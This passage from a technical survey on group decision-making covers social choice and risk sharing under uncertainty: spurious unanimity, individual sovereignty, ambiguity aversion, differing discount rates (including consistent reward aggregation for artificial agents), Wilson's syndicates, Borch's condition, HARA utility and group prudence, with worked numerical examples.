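Spurious unanimity can arise even when everyone considers the same range of probabilities. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think that the probability of a state is between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and would give Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. At a probability of 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good. Neither can Bob, who expects 10 at a probability of 0.2. If the group can't endorse an option that every member declines to endorse, it can't endorse the status quo. Yet the reform would lower their total utility from 0 to −40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always follows this rule can give positive weight to more than one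 member's tastes only if those members share a single probability.

They therefore apply the principle only when members' tastes do not conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob now both get 30 from the reform if the state occurs and −70 otherwise, so the reform is worthwhile only if the state's probability is at least 0.7. Ann's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3. A group that adopted only Ann's highest figure, 0.8, would approve the reform, although neither member is willing to call it at least as good as the status quo. The restricted principle rules this out. It requires that, whichever probability we pick from each member's range, the group's own set includes some average of those picked. If we pick 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, the group's set must include at least one probability from 0.3 to 0.6. Any such probability is below 0.7, so the group can't approve the reform.

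### When each member thinks the decision is theirs

Members may also care about one another's lives. In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) proposes that society should follow a person's preference whenever only that person's prospects are at stake. With known probabilities, society can follow this principle. If each person's own outcome matters to them independently of what happens to others, society must maximise a weighted sum of how much people value their own outcomes. Their preferences about others' outcomes can affect only the weights.

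The principle contradicts itself when people's beliefs differ, because they may disagree about whose prospects are at stake. In Mori's example, each of two people either gains or does not.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member's probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second member's probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Who gains under plan F | both | only the first | neither |
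| Who gains under plan G | neither | only the second | both |

The first member believes their own chance of gaining is 75% under F and 25% under G, while the second member's is 50% under either plan. The second member believes their own chance is 25% under F and 75% under G, while the first member's is 50% under either. Each therefore thinks the choice affects nobody else and claims the right to make it, but the first wants F and the second wants G.

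Mori uses the same remedy as Gilboa and colleagues, in which society defers to a person only if everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the outcomes. If at least one person cares about their own outcome, this restricted principle holds exactly when two conditions are met. Society's utility must be a positively weighted sum of people's utilities for their own outcomes, and its probabilities must be a weighted sum of people's probabilities. The weights on the probabilities add up to one but may be negative. The private-information problem remains, because if only A's payoff were at stake in Mongin and Pivato's three-state example, society would still have to let A choose the act that pays nothing.

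### Members who fear the worst

In *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin ask whether a group can satisfy both the ex ante and the ex post Pareto principles when neither the group nor its members need to maximise expected utility. They prove three impossibility results for subjective probabilities that may differ. If everyone shares the same probabilities, the group can satisfy both principles, and they work out which individual and group preferences allow this.

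Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, show that shared beliefs are not always enough. They consider people who have a set of probabilities and cautiously value each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Unlike the people in Bewley's model, these people can always rank two acts.

We can adapt one of their examples to the four outcomes used earlier. Suppose an act leads to B, where only the first member gains, or to C, where only the second gains, depending on which of two states occurs. Both members think the states could have any probabilities. Each values the act at 0, because in the worst case they are sure not to gain. Both are therefore indifferent between the act and D, where neither gains, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. But one member gains in either state. If the group gives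 both members positive weight, it prefers both B and C to D, so by statewise dominance it must prefer the act to D.

The members have the same beliefs here, so limiting the Pareto condition to shared beliefs doesn't help. Gajdos and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that members' tastes are diverse enough, and that the members and the group satisfy Independence for acts whose results do not depend on the state. They also assume a weak form of Savage's central axiom. Under these assumptions, a member who cares whether probabilities are known either dictates the group's preferences or has no influence on them. This holds whether the member likes or dislikes unknown probabilities.

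The group can avoid this problem by adding up its members' cautious valuations directly. It then values the act at 0 and respects unanimity, but it ranks the act below both of its possible results. Aggregation is also possible if all the members have the same preferences among lotteries with known probabilities, because members then never fear opposite states as a result of wanting opposite outcomes.

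### Adding people up without expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) reach a more positive result in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*. They assume known probabilities and a single ranking of the prospects a person might face, which they apply to everyone. This ranking contains all the comparisons within and between people's lives. Even if it violates Independence or Continuity, or is incomplete, their axioms determine exactly one ranking for the group.

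For each option, the group forms a single lottery that gives an equal chance of facing each member's prospects, as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. It then compares these lotteries using the individual ranking. In the four-outcome example, a randomly chosen member has a 50% chance of gaining whether the group chooses B for certain, a coin flip between B and C, or a coin flip between A and D. The group is therefore indifferent among the three and gives no weight to fairness, as in Harsanyi's theorem. McCarthy and colleagues show that if the individual ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, the group maximises expected total utility.

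If it doesn't, the group may override a member's preference when the choice affects nobody else. Suppose there are three levels of welfare: 0, 0.3 and 1. Everyone is pessimistic and values a lottery at 0.3 times the square of the chance of getting at least 0.3, plus 0.7 times the square of the chance of getting 1. A certain 0.3 is worth 0.3 and an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.25, so the first member prefers the certain 0.3. The second member has a welfare of 1 either way.

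With the certain option, the combined lottery is an even chance of 1 or 0.3, worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. With the gamble, it is a 75% chance of 1, worth about 0.56. The group therefore chooses the gamble, even though the only person affected prefers the certain option. So utilitarian features can survive without expected utility, but Strong Pareto may fail.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives expected utility from two weak dominance conditions, one across states and one across people, without assuming it for either individuals or society. If an option is drawn as a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each state, the two conditions make its value a sum across both rows and columns. The result also covers populations of different sizes. It does not apply to the pessimistic group above, because that group can rank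 an option lower even though one person's row is better and the other's is unchanged.

### Members who discount the future differently

Disagreement about patience creates a similar problem, with dates in place of states. An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for each year of delay. Suppose one member's factor is 0.5 and the other's is 0.9, and the group adds their values with equal weights.

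| Years of delay | Impatient member | Patient member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| 11 | 0.0005 | 0.314 | 0.314 |

The sum is not exponential, because it falls by 30% in the first year, 24% in the second and 10% in the eleventh, rather than by the same proportion each year. The impatient member's share shrinks so fast that the group's attitude to the distant future comes almost entirely from the patient member.

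This makes the group change its plans. Offered 100 now or 130 in a year, it values them at 200 and 182 and takes the 100. Offered 100 in ten years or 130 in eleven, it values them at about 35 and 41 and decides to wait for the 130. But if it repeats the calculation after ten years, it will take the 100. Neither member alone would switch, because the impatient one always prefers the 100 and the patient one always prefers the 130.

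The group could adopt a single discount factor between its members' factors, such as 0.7. If each option is a single reward at a known date, this never goes against a unanimous preference. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can do so for time lotteries, in which a reward arrives at a random date. Suppose one project pays now with probability 0.16 and in two years with probability 0.84. Another pays the same amount in one year with probability 0.65 and in three years with probability 0.35. The impatient member values the first project at 0.370 and the second at 0.369, and the patient member values them at 0.8404 and 0.8402. Both prefer the first project, but a group with a factor of 0.7 values the projects at 0.572 and 0.575 and chooses the second.

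Mu and colleagues prove that if the members share a utility function for rewards, and the group respects unanimity and maximises expected discounted utility with a constant discount rate, then the group must copy one member. They also show that the group can avoid this by finding the certain date that each member considers as good as the random one, then taking a weighted average of these dates. For example, the impatient member considers a reward that comes either now or in two years, with equal chances, as good as a certain one after 0.68 years. For the patient member, the equivalent delay is 0.95 years. With equal weights, the group treats the reward as if it came after 0.81 years.

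A group that does this respects unanimity, and adding the same delay to two options never changes which one it prefers, even if the delay is random. Any group that has both properties, and whose preferences are suitably continuous and favour larger and earlier rewards, must use some weighted average of this kind. But unless one member has all the weight, the group's preferences violate Independence.

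Pitis (2023) argues in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that an artificial agent serving several people or goals with different time preferences needs non-Markovian rewards to combine those objectives consistently. Engineers often train such agents with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The function is Markovian if that number depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier.

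Pitis illustrates the problem using an agent that chooses between work and play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Always playing has a total value of 1, always working has a value of 3, and playing for one day and then always working has a value of 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it plays again and ends up always playing, which is the worst of the three options.

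Pitis proves that this conflict is general. Suppose the separate preferences and the combined one satisfy the vNM axioms, the combined preference satisfies Pareto indifference and gives every goal some weight, and the agent always carries out its earlier plans. Then all the goals must have the same discount factor. As in the proof for beliefs, comparing coefficients shows that each goal's discount factor must equal the agent's.

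The agent can avoid the conflict by remembering one extra number per goal, the weight that goal has left. Its rewards then depend on the past as well as the present. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Playing for another day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

The drawback of this consistency is that the more patient goal gradually comes to outweigh the other. After ten days, play has less than a three-hundredth of the weight of work. If the goals belong to different people, the impatient ones lose almost all their influence, and people who arrive later may object to weights fixed before their time. Pitis therefore also proposes a rule that gives up some consistency to be fairer between generations.

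## When does a group that shares a risky payoff choose like one person?

In most of the examples so far, each outcome fixed how every member fared. Business partners, by contrast, can divide the money from a venture however they like, and differently for each possible result. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), the economist Robert Wilson used "syndicate" to mean a group that makes a common decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff.

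Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, describe three oil companies that could buy a drilling lease together. The companies can decide whether to buy before agreeing on how to divide the costs and revenues if the decision would be the same under every efficient division. In that case the group has its own attitude to risk, and a manager could decide for it. Otherwise the group's attitude to risk depends on how the costs and revenues are divided.

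Suppose for now that the members agree on the probabilities, dislike risk and care only about their own money.

### A gamble that neither member would take alone

Two people can take a gamble with an even chance of winning 30 or losing 15. Their decision depends on their risk tolerance, −u′/u″, where u′ is marginal utility (the extra utility from a little more money) and u″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes as wealth grows. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, gives the rule of thumb that someone with a risk tolerance of r is roughly indifferent between taking and refusing an even chance of winning r or losing half of r.

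Both members have exponential utility, −e^(−w/T), where w is wealth and T is risk tolerance, which doesn't change with wealth. T is 10 for the first member and 30 for the second. Taking the whole gamble alone would be as bad as a certain loss of about 8.2 for the first member and 0.25 for the second, so both refuse.

Now suppose the first member takes a quarter of the gamble and the second takes three quarters. The first wins 7.5 or loses 3.75, which is as good to them as a certain gain of 0.37. The second wins 22.5 or loses 11.25, which is as good as a certain gain of 1.11, so both accept. The two certain gains add up to 1.48, which is what the whole gamble would be worth to one person with exponential utility and a tolerance of 40, the sum of the members' tolerances.

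An equal split would waste most of this gain. Half the gamble is equivalent to a certain loss of 1.57 for the first member and a certain gain of 1.69 for the second. The second could pay the first to take part, but their combined gain would be only 0.12.

### Borch's condition

Suppose that in one outcome an extra cent would add 2 to the first member's utility and 1 to the second's, while in another, equally likely outcome it would add 1 to each. The second member agrees to give the first one cent in the first outcome, and the first agrees to give the second 1.5 cents in the other. The first member then gains 2 in one outcome and loses 1.5 in the other, while the second loses 1 and gains 1.5. Both are better off on average, so their original agreement was not efficient.

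A swap like this is possible whenever the ratio of the members' marginal utilities differs between outcomes. Efficient sharing therefore keeps the ratio constant, which means that there are weights a and b such that, in every outcome,

a·u₁′(x₁) = b·u₂′(x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the members' wealth in that outcome. The agreement then maximises the sum of the members' expected utilities with these weights. Economists call this Borch's condition, after Karl Borch, who studied how insurance companies pass risks to one another. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, also showed that companies that simply trade at a market price will not in general share risks efficiently, so they have to negotiate.

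Under the condition, each member's wealth depends only on the total, whatever mix of successes and failures produced it. Insurers can share risks efficiently by pooling all their claims and dividing the total, as *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) explains in summarising Borch's result. The same paper stresses that efficiency does not determine the weights, and different weights give infinitely many efficient agreements.

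For the two exponential members, the condition is

(a/10)·e^(−x₁/10) = (b/30)·e^(−x₂/30).

Taking logarithms shows that x₁/10 − x₂/30 must be the same in every outcome. If x is the total payoff, this gives x₁ = x/4 + k and x₂ = 3x/4 − k, where k is a fixed amount. The weights affect only k, so however the members bargain, the first bears a quarter of the risk and the second three quarters.

### A utility function for the total

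With the weights fixed, we can define the group's utility for a total x as the maximum of a·u₁(x₁) + b·u₂(x₂) over all divisions of x. The members can choose the best division separately for each outcome, so the best venture for the group is the one with the highest expected value of this function. A syndicate of risk-averse people with fixed weights and agreed probabilities therefore always has a vNM utility function for its total wealth.

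Financial economists use collective utility functions to manage pooled money. *Optimal collective investment under regulatory uncertainty* (2026) considers pension savers and other investors who differ in risk aversion and do not trade in the market themselves. A manager invests for all of them by maximising a single weighted utility function, then divides the final wealth using the same weights.

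The group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances. Efficient sharing keeps the ratios between members' marginal utilities fixed, so when the total rises slightly, everyone's marginal utility must fall by the same percentage. Each member's marginal utility falls by their extra money divided by their tolerance, so the extra money must be divided in proportion to tolerance. In the example, the members' tolerances are 10 and 30, so an extra 4 is split into 1 for the first member and 3 for the second, and each person's marginal utility falls by about 10%. The group's marginal utility also falls by about 10%, so its tolerance is 4 divided by 10%, or 40.

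Eliashberg and Winkler (1981), in *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making*, reach similar formulas without assuming that people care only about their own money. Each member has a utility function over the whole list of payoffs, so a partner may prefer an equal division or think that a colleague deserves more. The group adds these functions with positive weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and chooses the best division of each possible total. If the weighted sum can be written with a separate term for each person's payoff, the group's risk tolerance for the total is the sum of its risk tolerances for the separate payoffs. Each person's share of extra money then grows with the group's risk tolerance for that person's payoff.

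The best way to share a risky payoff depends on whether the group's members are risk-averse. If two people each have a utility equal to the square of their money, dividing 10 equally gives each a utility of 25, whereas tossing a coin for the whole 10 gives each an expected utility of 50. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (2024) proves that when everyone is risk-seeking, efficient sharing always gives the entire payoff to one person. For given weights, such a group also has a utility function, but it is risk-seeking like its members.

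### When the shares are already fixed

A company usually cannot divide its profits differently for each outcome. It pays shareholders in proportion to their shares, whether or not this is efficient. Smith considers how such a company should treat risk if it must never act against its shareholders' unanimous preferences.

A shareholder with a fraction s of the company and a tolerance of T wants it to act with a tolerance of T/s. If our two members own equal shares, the first wants the company to have a tolerance of 20 and the second wants 60. The first wants it to treat the gamble over 30 and −15 as equivalent to a certain loss of 3.1, and the second to a certain gain of 3.4. Smith proves that the company's valuation must lie between the valuations its shareholders want, but unanimity doesn't determine where. If the company also satisfies the vNM axioms, it maximises a weighted sum of the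 shareholders' utilities, and its valuation depends on the weights. If the members instead own a quarter and three quarters, both want a tolerance of 40, so the weights make no difference.

This reasoning implies that large companies should accept far more risk than any of their owners would. A shareholder with a risk tolerance of $20,000 who owns a millionth of a company wants it to have a tolerance of $20 billion, at least for risks unrelated to the shareholder's other wealth. Some decision analysts recommend a risk tolerance of about 20% of a company's market value. Smith finds that a large company with reasonably diversified shareholders should usually have a much higher tolerance than analysts suggest.

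### Wilson's question

Wilson asked when a syndicate could have a "surrogate" utility function and surrogate probabilities, so that it would choose like one consistent person. It always can if the members agree on the probabilities and have already settled their weights. The oil companies have not yet agreed on a division, so they need a group utility function that ranks ventures the same way for all weights.

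The rule for adding tolerances shows how rarely this happens. Moving one unit of wealth between two members must leave the sum of their tolerances unchanged. So at every division of every total, the first member's tolerance must rise with wealth at the same rate as the second's. This is possible only if both rates are constant and equal. Each member's tolerance must therefore have the form

T = βw + α,

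where α may differ between members but β must be the same for all. Utility functions with tolerances of this form are called HARA, for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion, and β determines their shape. Exponential utility has β = 0 and logarithmic utility has β = 1. The square root has β = 2.

If every member has HARA utility with the same β, the group's risk tolerance is β times its total wealth plus the sum of the members' α's, however that wealth is divided. For example, two people with logarithmic utility and weights of 1 and 3 receive 25% and 75% of the total. If the weights are swapped, so are the shares, but the group's risk tolerance equals its total wealth either way.

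This fails when the members' utility functions have different shapes. Suppose one member has logarithmic utility, the other's utility is the square root of wealth, and together they own 100. At a wealth of w, the first member's risk tolerance is w and the second's is 2w. If the first has 90 and the second has 10, the group's tolerance is 90 + 20 = 110. If they swap, it is 10 + 180 = 190. Suppose they are then offered an even chance of winning 21 or losing 18. They can divide the gamble in a way that suits them both if the square-root member has the 90, but not if the logarithmic member does.

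A HARA group whose members' utility functions have the same shape can also use simpler agreements. Each member takes a constant proportion of every gain or loss, after a fixed payment if necessary, and the group can share several ventures separately without losing anything. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that other groups may need much more complicated contracts. If such a group owns a portfolio of stocks, a member's share of the profit on one stock may have to depend on how all the other stocks perform, and may have to differ between the first dollar of profit and the tenth.

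Even a group whose members have utility functions of the right form may not choose like one person if the members face private risks that they can't share. Each member's utility for the shared payoff is then an average over their private risk. Exponential utility keeps its form, because an independent private risk only multiplies the function by a constant, but logarithmic utility generally does not. Someone with logarithmic utility whose other wealth is equally likely to be 50 or 150 has a risk tolerance of 60 for small new risks. A guaranteed extra 100 raises it to about 176, and a further 100 raises it to about 284, so the tolerance no longer rises in a straight line with wealth.

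### Why the choice depends on the division

Pratt and Zeckhauser use a graph to show what goes wrong in other groups. Each axis measures one member's utility, and each point gives both members' utilities in one outcome. If the members share a risk efficiently, all its outcomes satisfy Borch's condition with the same weights. The points that satisfy it for a given pair of weights form a curve, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call an expansion path.

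Their example has one member with logarithmic utility and another with exponential utility. Suppose the first has a wealth of 300 and the second has a risk tolerance of 100. The second's starting wealth makes no difference, so let x₂ be the second's gain or loss. Borch's condition then requires the quantity

x₁·e^(−x₂/100)

to be the same in every outcome. At the start it is 300.

Suppose the group is offered a gamble with an even chance of winning about 761 or losing about 259. If it wins, the first member's wealth rises to 900 and the second gains 161. If it loses, the first member's wealth falls to 100 and the second loses 59. The quantity is 900 × 0.2 = 180 after a win and 100 × 1.8 = 180 after a loss, so the sharing is efficient. The first member is indifferent to the gamble, because the logarithm of their starting wealth, 300, is halfway between the logarithms of 100 and 900. The second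 is also indifferent, because their utility is −0.2 after a win and −1.8 after a loss, and the average is their starting utility of −1.

Both outcomes of the gamble lie on the path for 180, but the gamble gives the members the same expected utilities as the starting point, which lies on the path for 300. This can happen because the path is curved, so the average of two points on it usually lies off it.

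The difference between 180 and 300 affects how much utility one member gains when the other gives some up. If they do nothing and the first gives the second some money, the second gains 3 units of utility for each unit the first gives up. If they take the gamble and adjust the division, the second gains only 1.8. The Pareto frontiers for the two choices, which show the best combinations of expected utility each can produce, therefore cross at the starting point. The gamble is better if the group wants to favour the first member, and doing nothing is better if it wants to favour the second.

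In a group whose members have HARA utility of the same shape, every path is a straight line. For two people with logarithmic utility, the ratio of their wealth is constant along a path, so the difference between their utilities is constant too. The average of two points on a path therefore lies on the same path, the rates match, and no frontiers cross.

### Tossing a coin between two rejected risks

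The members can exploit the two rates by tossing a coin. If it lands heads, they turn down the gamble, and the first member gives up 0.01 units of utility so that the second gains 0.03. If it lands tails, they take the gamble and divide it so that the first gains 0.01 and the second loses 0.018. On average, the first breaks even and the second gains.

The surplus is large enough that the members can accept a coin toss between two options even though they would accept neither option by itself. Suppose one option is to pay 1 for certain, and the other is an even chance of winning 760 or losing 260. No division of a certain loss is acceptable to both members. The gamble pays slightly less, win or lose, than the one that could only just match their starting position, so no division of it satisfies both members either. But both gain if they agree to toss a coin between the two options and divide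 the results as follows.

| Result | Probability | First member's wealth | Second member's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group pays 1 | 50% | 280 | +19 |
| The group wins 760 | 25% | 920 | +140 |
| The group loses 260 | 25% | 113 | −73 |

This is as good for the first member as a certain rise in wealth from 300 to 300.5, and as good for the second as a certain gain of 0.6.

These choices violate Independence, so no vNM utility function can represent them. Pratt and Zeckhauser call an acceptable lottery between unacceptable risks a Horror, short for "Happily Okays Randomized Risks Over Rejects". Each member wants only more money and less risk, so fairness plays no role here, unlike in the coin flips of Diamond's objection to Harsanyi.

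The feasible set for any single risk is already convex, so tossing a coin doesn't help. The union of two such sets may have a dent where their frontiers cross, and a coin toss lets the members reach points in the dent. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare this with a couple choosing between tennis in the Bahamas and shopping in Paris. Each would rather stay at home than go on the other's holiday, but both may prefer tossing a coin to staying at home.

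The general proof shows that almost any starting point can play the same role as the one in the example. The expansion paths are like filaments in a rope. If a filament is bent, every point on it that is inside the rope also lies on a straight line between two points of another filament. Those two points can be the outcomes of a gamble that averages to the starting point but has different weights. The gamble's frontier must then cross the frontier for doing nothing, and making both options slightly worse produces a Horror. So, unless all the members have HARA utility of the same shape, at almost every level of their wealth the group will accept some lottery between risks it would reject singly.

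Wilson began this analysis, and Donald Wallace obtained the central result in an unpublished 1974 thesis. Pratt (2000), in *Efficient Risk Sharing*, later identified all the exceptions covered by the word "almost", which are linear sharing rules that happen to make the members agree. For example, two people with the same utility function and equal weights always split the total equally. Their expansion path is the diagonal, which is straight even if their utility isn't HARA. With any other weights their path will usually bend, so identical tastes don't guarantee a straight path. Pratt proves that a group outside the HARA class can have at most one such rule, except for some "periodic" variants of HARA that have a countable number.

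The theorem doesn't show that Horrors are important. In the example, the members risk hundreds of units to gain about half a unit each. Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledge that bizarre choices may be rare because of people's preferences or the procedures groups use.

### When members disagree about the odds

Members with different beliefs can also gain by betting against each other. Efficient sharing then requires

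a·p₁·u₁′(x₁) = b·p₂·u₂′(x₂)

in every state, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two members give to that state. Someone who thinks a state is likely should receive more money in it.

If the exponential member with a tolerance of 10 thinks there is an 80% chance that the price of oil will rise, and the one with a tolerance of 30 thinks the chance is 50%, the first should still get a quarter of the venture's payoff and the second three quarters. They should also make a side bet in which the second pays the first about 3.5 if the price rises, and the first pays the second about 6.9 if it doesn't. The side bet is the same whichever venture they choose.

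The group then chooses ventures like one person with a risk tolerance of 40 and a probability that is a compromise between the members' probabilities. The compromise is a geometric average, as in Dietrich's rule for combining beliefs, but each member's influence is proportional to their risk tolerance, regardless of how well informed they are. The first member's odds are 4 to 1 and the second's are even, so the group's odds are the fourth root of 4, about 1.41 to 1, or a probability of 59%. If the members swapped tolerances, the group's probability would be 74%.

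Logarithmic utility now works less well. For given weights, two such members still act like one person with logarithmic utility, but the group's probability is now the weighted average of theirs. With equal weights it is 65%, and with weights of 3 and 1 it is 72.5%. Suppose the group has a total of 100 and can take a venture that wins 10 if the price rises and loses 20 otherwise. It should refuse with equal weights and accept with weights of 3 and 1. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that when beliefs differ, a group avoids Horrors only if every member has exponential utility. All other groups have them at almost every wealth position.

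It is debatable whether a group should welcome the side bets. They are efficient only when each member judges them by their own beliefs, so they rest on the kind of unanimity that Mongin called spurious. Pratt and Zeckhauser concede that differences in belief arguably make ex ante efficiency a less compelling standard. Exponential groups also don't refute Mongin's impossibility theorem. They rank total payoffs consistently, and their members can add side bets afterwards, but the theorem still applies to any ranking that also covers who gets what.

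### Correcting Wilson

Wilson also asked when a group whose members hold different beliefs acts like one person for a fixed set of weights. In general, it does so only if it can separate how likely a state is from how much extra money would be worth in that state. Wilson's *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) had already worked out a special case, with explicit formulas for combining the members' risk preferences and probabilities.

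A group can fail to choose like one person when its members have different beliefs. In *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981) consider a member with logarithmic utility and a member with square-root utility, who share a payoff that depends on a number between 0 and 1. The logarithmic member thinks all numbers are equally likely, while the square-root member thinks numbers near 1 are twice as likely as numbers near one half. With equal weights, the group values money as though numbers near 1 were about 1.46 times as likely as numbers near one half when its total payoff is 2, and about 1.79 times as likely when the total is 20. As the total grows, the square-root member bears more of the risk and has more influence on the group's apparent beliefs, so no single set of probabilities can describe the group.

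Wilson stated that a group with different beliefs acts like one person if and only if, in each state, every member's share is a linear function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showed that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary. In a version of their counterexample, two members with logarithmic utility put the chance of a rise in the oil price at 80% and 50%. With equal weights, they act together like one person who puts it at 65%. A third member, with square-root utility, also puts it at 65%, so the three of them act like one person too. With suitable weights, the pair gets 1 out of a total of 2, 2 out of 6, and 4 out of 20, and the third member gets the rest, so the shares are not linear.

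This group can act like one person only because its members combine in a particular order. If the third member first joined the one who believes 50%, those two could not act like one person. Anyone thinking of joining them would need to know both people's beliefs and tastes, because no single utility function and set of probabilities would describe the pair. Amershi and Stoeckenius prove that linear sharing is necessary if every subgroup must also be able to act like one person, and also if the group must act like one person whatever its members believe.

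### Choosing the weights first

Harsanyi assumes that the group has a single consistent ranking from the start, which here would have to cover every way of dividing the money, but a syndicate starts without such a ranking. It leaves the status quo only if every member consents, and the divisions that win consent to different ventures may require different weights on members' utilities.

The logarithmic and exponential members could choose consistently by fixing their weights in advance. Suppose they choose the weights for which their present holdings are the best division of what they own. They would then accept the gamble over 760 and −260 without tossing a coin, because it raises their expected group utility. Under the best division for those weights, the first member would be as well off as with a certain wealth of about 346, up from 300, but the second would be as badly off as with a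 certain loss of about 30. The second would veto this if consent were still required, so to be consistent the group needs the second to give up that veto before knowing which ventures will come along, perhaps in the hope of gaining from others. A group whose members agree on the probabilities and have HARA utility of the same shape doesn't face this problem, because whenever a venture raises expected group utility, some division of the payoff makes every member better off.

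## Is a group of prudent people prudent?

Once a syndicate has settled its weights and agreed on the probabilities, it has a vNM utility function for its total wealth and chooses among ventures like one person. But its preferences may not resemble those of any member. Even if every member would save more if the future became riskier, and would buy fewer shares if their job became less secure, the group might not do the same.

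Miles Kimball's *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1989) distinguishes risk aversion, which is how much someone dislikes uncertainty, from prudence, which is how strongly they prepare for it. It measures prudence as P = −u‴/u″, where u″ and u‴ are the second and third derivatives of utility.

The third derivative matters because it determines whether risk leads people to save more. Someone choosing how much to spend this year compares the marginal utility of money now with its expected marginal utility next year, so a risk to next year's income increases saving only if it raises that expected marginal utility. With quadratic utility, marginal utility is a straight line, so an equal chance of gaining or losing 10 leaves its average unchanged. The person dislikes the risk but saves nothing extra. If marginal utility is a curve that flattens as wealth grows, the loss raises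 it by more than the gain lowers it, and the person saves more. For a small risk with an average of zero, Kimball shows that the extra wealth needed to keep current spending unchanged is about P times half the variance. If P is 0.02, an equal chance of gaining or losing 10 has a variance of 100 and requires about 1 in extra wealth.

A group's prudence has a simple formula, which Suen (2018), in *Standard Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk Sharing*, derives from Wilson's results:

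P = s₁²P₁ + s₂²P₂ + … + sₙ²Pₙ.

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the members' prudence at their own wealth, and s₁ to sₙ are their shares of the group's risk tolerance, which under efficient sharing are also their shares of any small gain or loss. If every member is prudent, every term is positive, so the group is prudent in the basic sense that its prudence is positive. The group is always less prudent about its total wealth than its most prudent member is about their own. Ten identical people who share everything equally have, as a group, a tenth of the prudence and a tenth of the risk aversion that each has alone.

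The difficulties start with the way prudence changes as the group gets richer.

### How tolerance changes with wealth

The group's risk tolerance T is the sum of its members' tolerances, as the previous section explained. When total wealth rises by one unit, member i receives sᵢ of it, and that member's tolerance rises by sᵢ times its own slope, Tᵢ′. The slope of the group's tolerance is therefore

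T′ = s₁T₁′ + s₂T₂′ + … + sₙTₙ′,

an average of the members' slopes. It can't lie outside their range, so if everyone becomes more tolerant of risk as they get richer, the group does too.

This settles one fact about prudence. Differentiating T = −u′/u″ gives T′ = TP − 1, and so

P = (1 + T′)/T.

Risk aversion is 1/T, where T is risk tolerance, so prudence exceeds risk aversion exactly when risk tolerance rises with wealth. According to Kimball, someone whose prudence exceeds their risk aversion will cut their current spending when they take on a new risk, even if they receive just enough money to make them willing to bear it. If every member's prudence exceeds their risk aversion, the group's does too.

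For the next step we need to know how the shares change. A member whose tolerance rises faster than the group average takes a growing share of each further gain, at the rate sᵢ(Tᵢ′ − T′)/T. Differentiating T′ with this in mind gives a formula that Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, put at the centre of their analysis:

T″ = Σ sᵢ²Tᵢ″ + (1/T) Σ sᵢ(Tᵢ′ − T′)².

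The last sum is the variance of the members' slopes, weighted by their shares, so it is never negative. If every member's tolerance is convex, meaning its slope never falls as wealth grows, the group's tolerance is convex too. If every member's tolerance is a straight line but the slopes differ, the group's tolerance is strictly convex, so the group does not belong to the HARA class even though all its members do.

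In the earlier example of a member with logarithmic utility and one with square-root utility, their risk tolerances at wealth w are w and 2w. With suitable weights, the logarithmic member gets 1 of a total of 2, 2 of a total of 6, and 4 of a total of 20, and the other member gets the rest. The group's risk tolerance at these totals is 3, 10 and 36. Relative risk aversion, which is wealth divided by risk tolerance, is always 1 for the logarithmic member and 0.5 for the other, but for the group it falls from 0.67 to 0.60 and then to 0.56. It approaches 1 when the pair is very poor. When the pair is very rich, it approaches 0.5 because the square-root member has nearly all of the money and bears nearly all of the risk.

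### When concave tolerance turns convex

A group is less certain to inherit concave tolerance, meaning tolerance whose slope falls as wealth grows. The concavity of the members' own tolerances lowers T″, but differences between their slopes raise it, and either effect can be larger.

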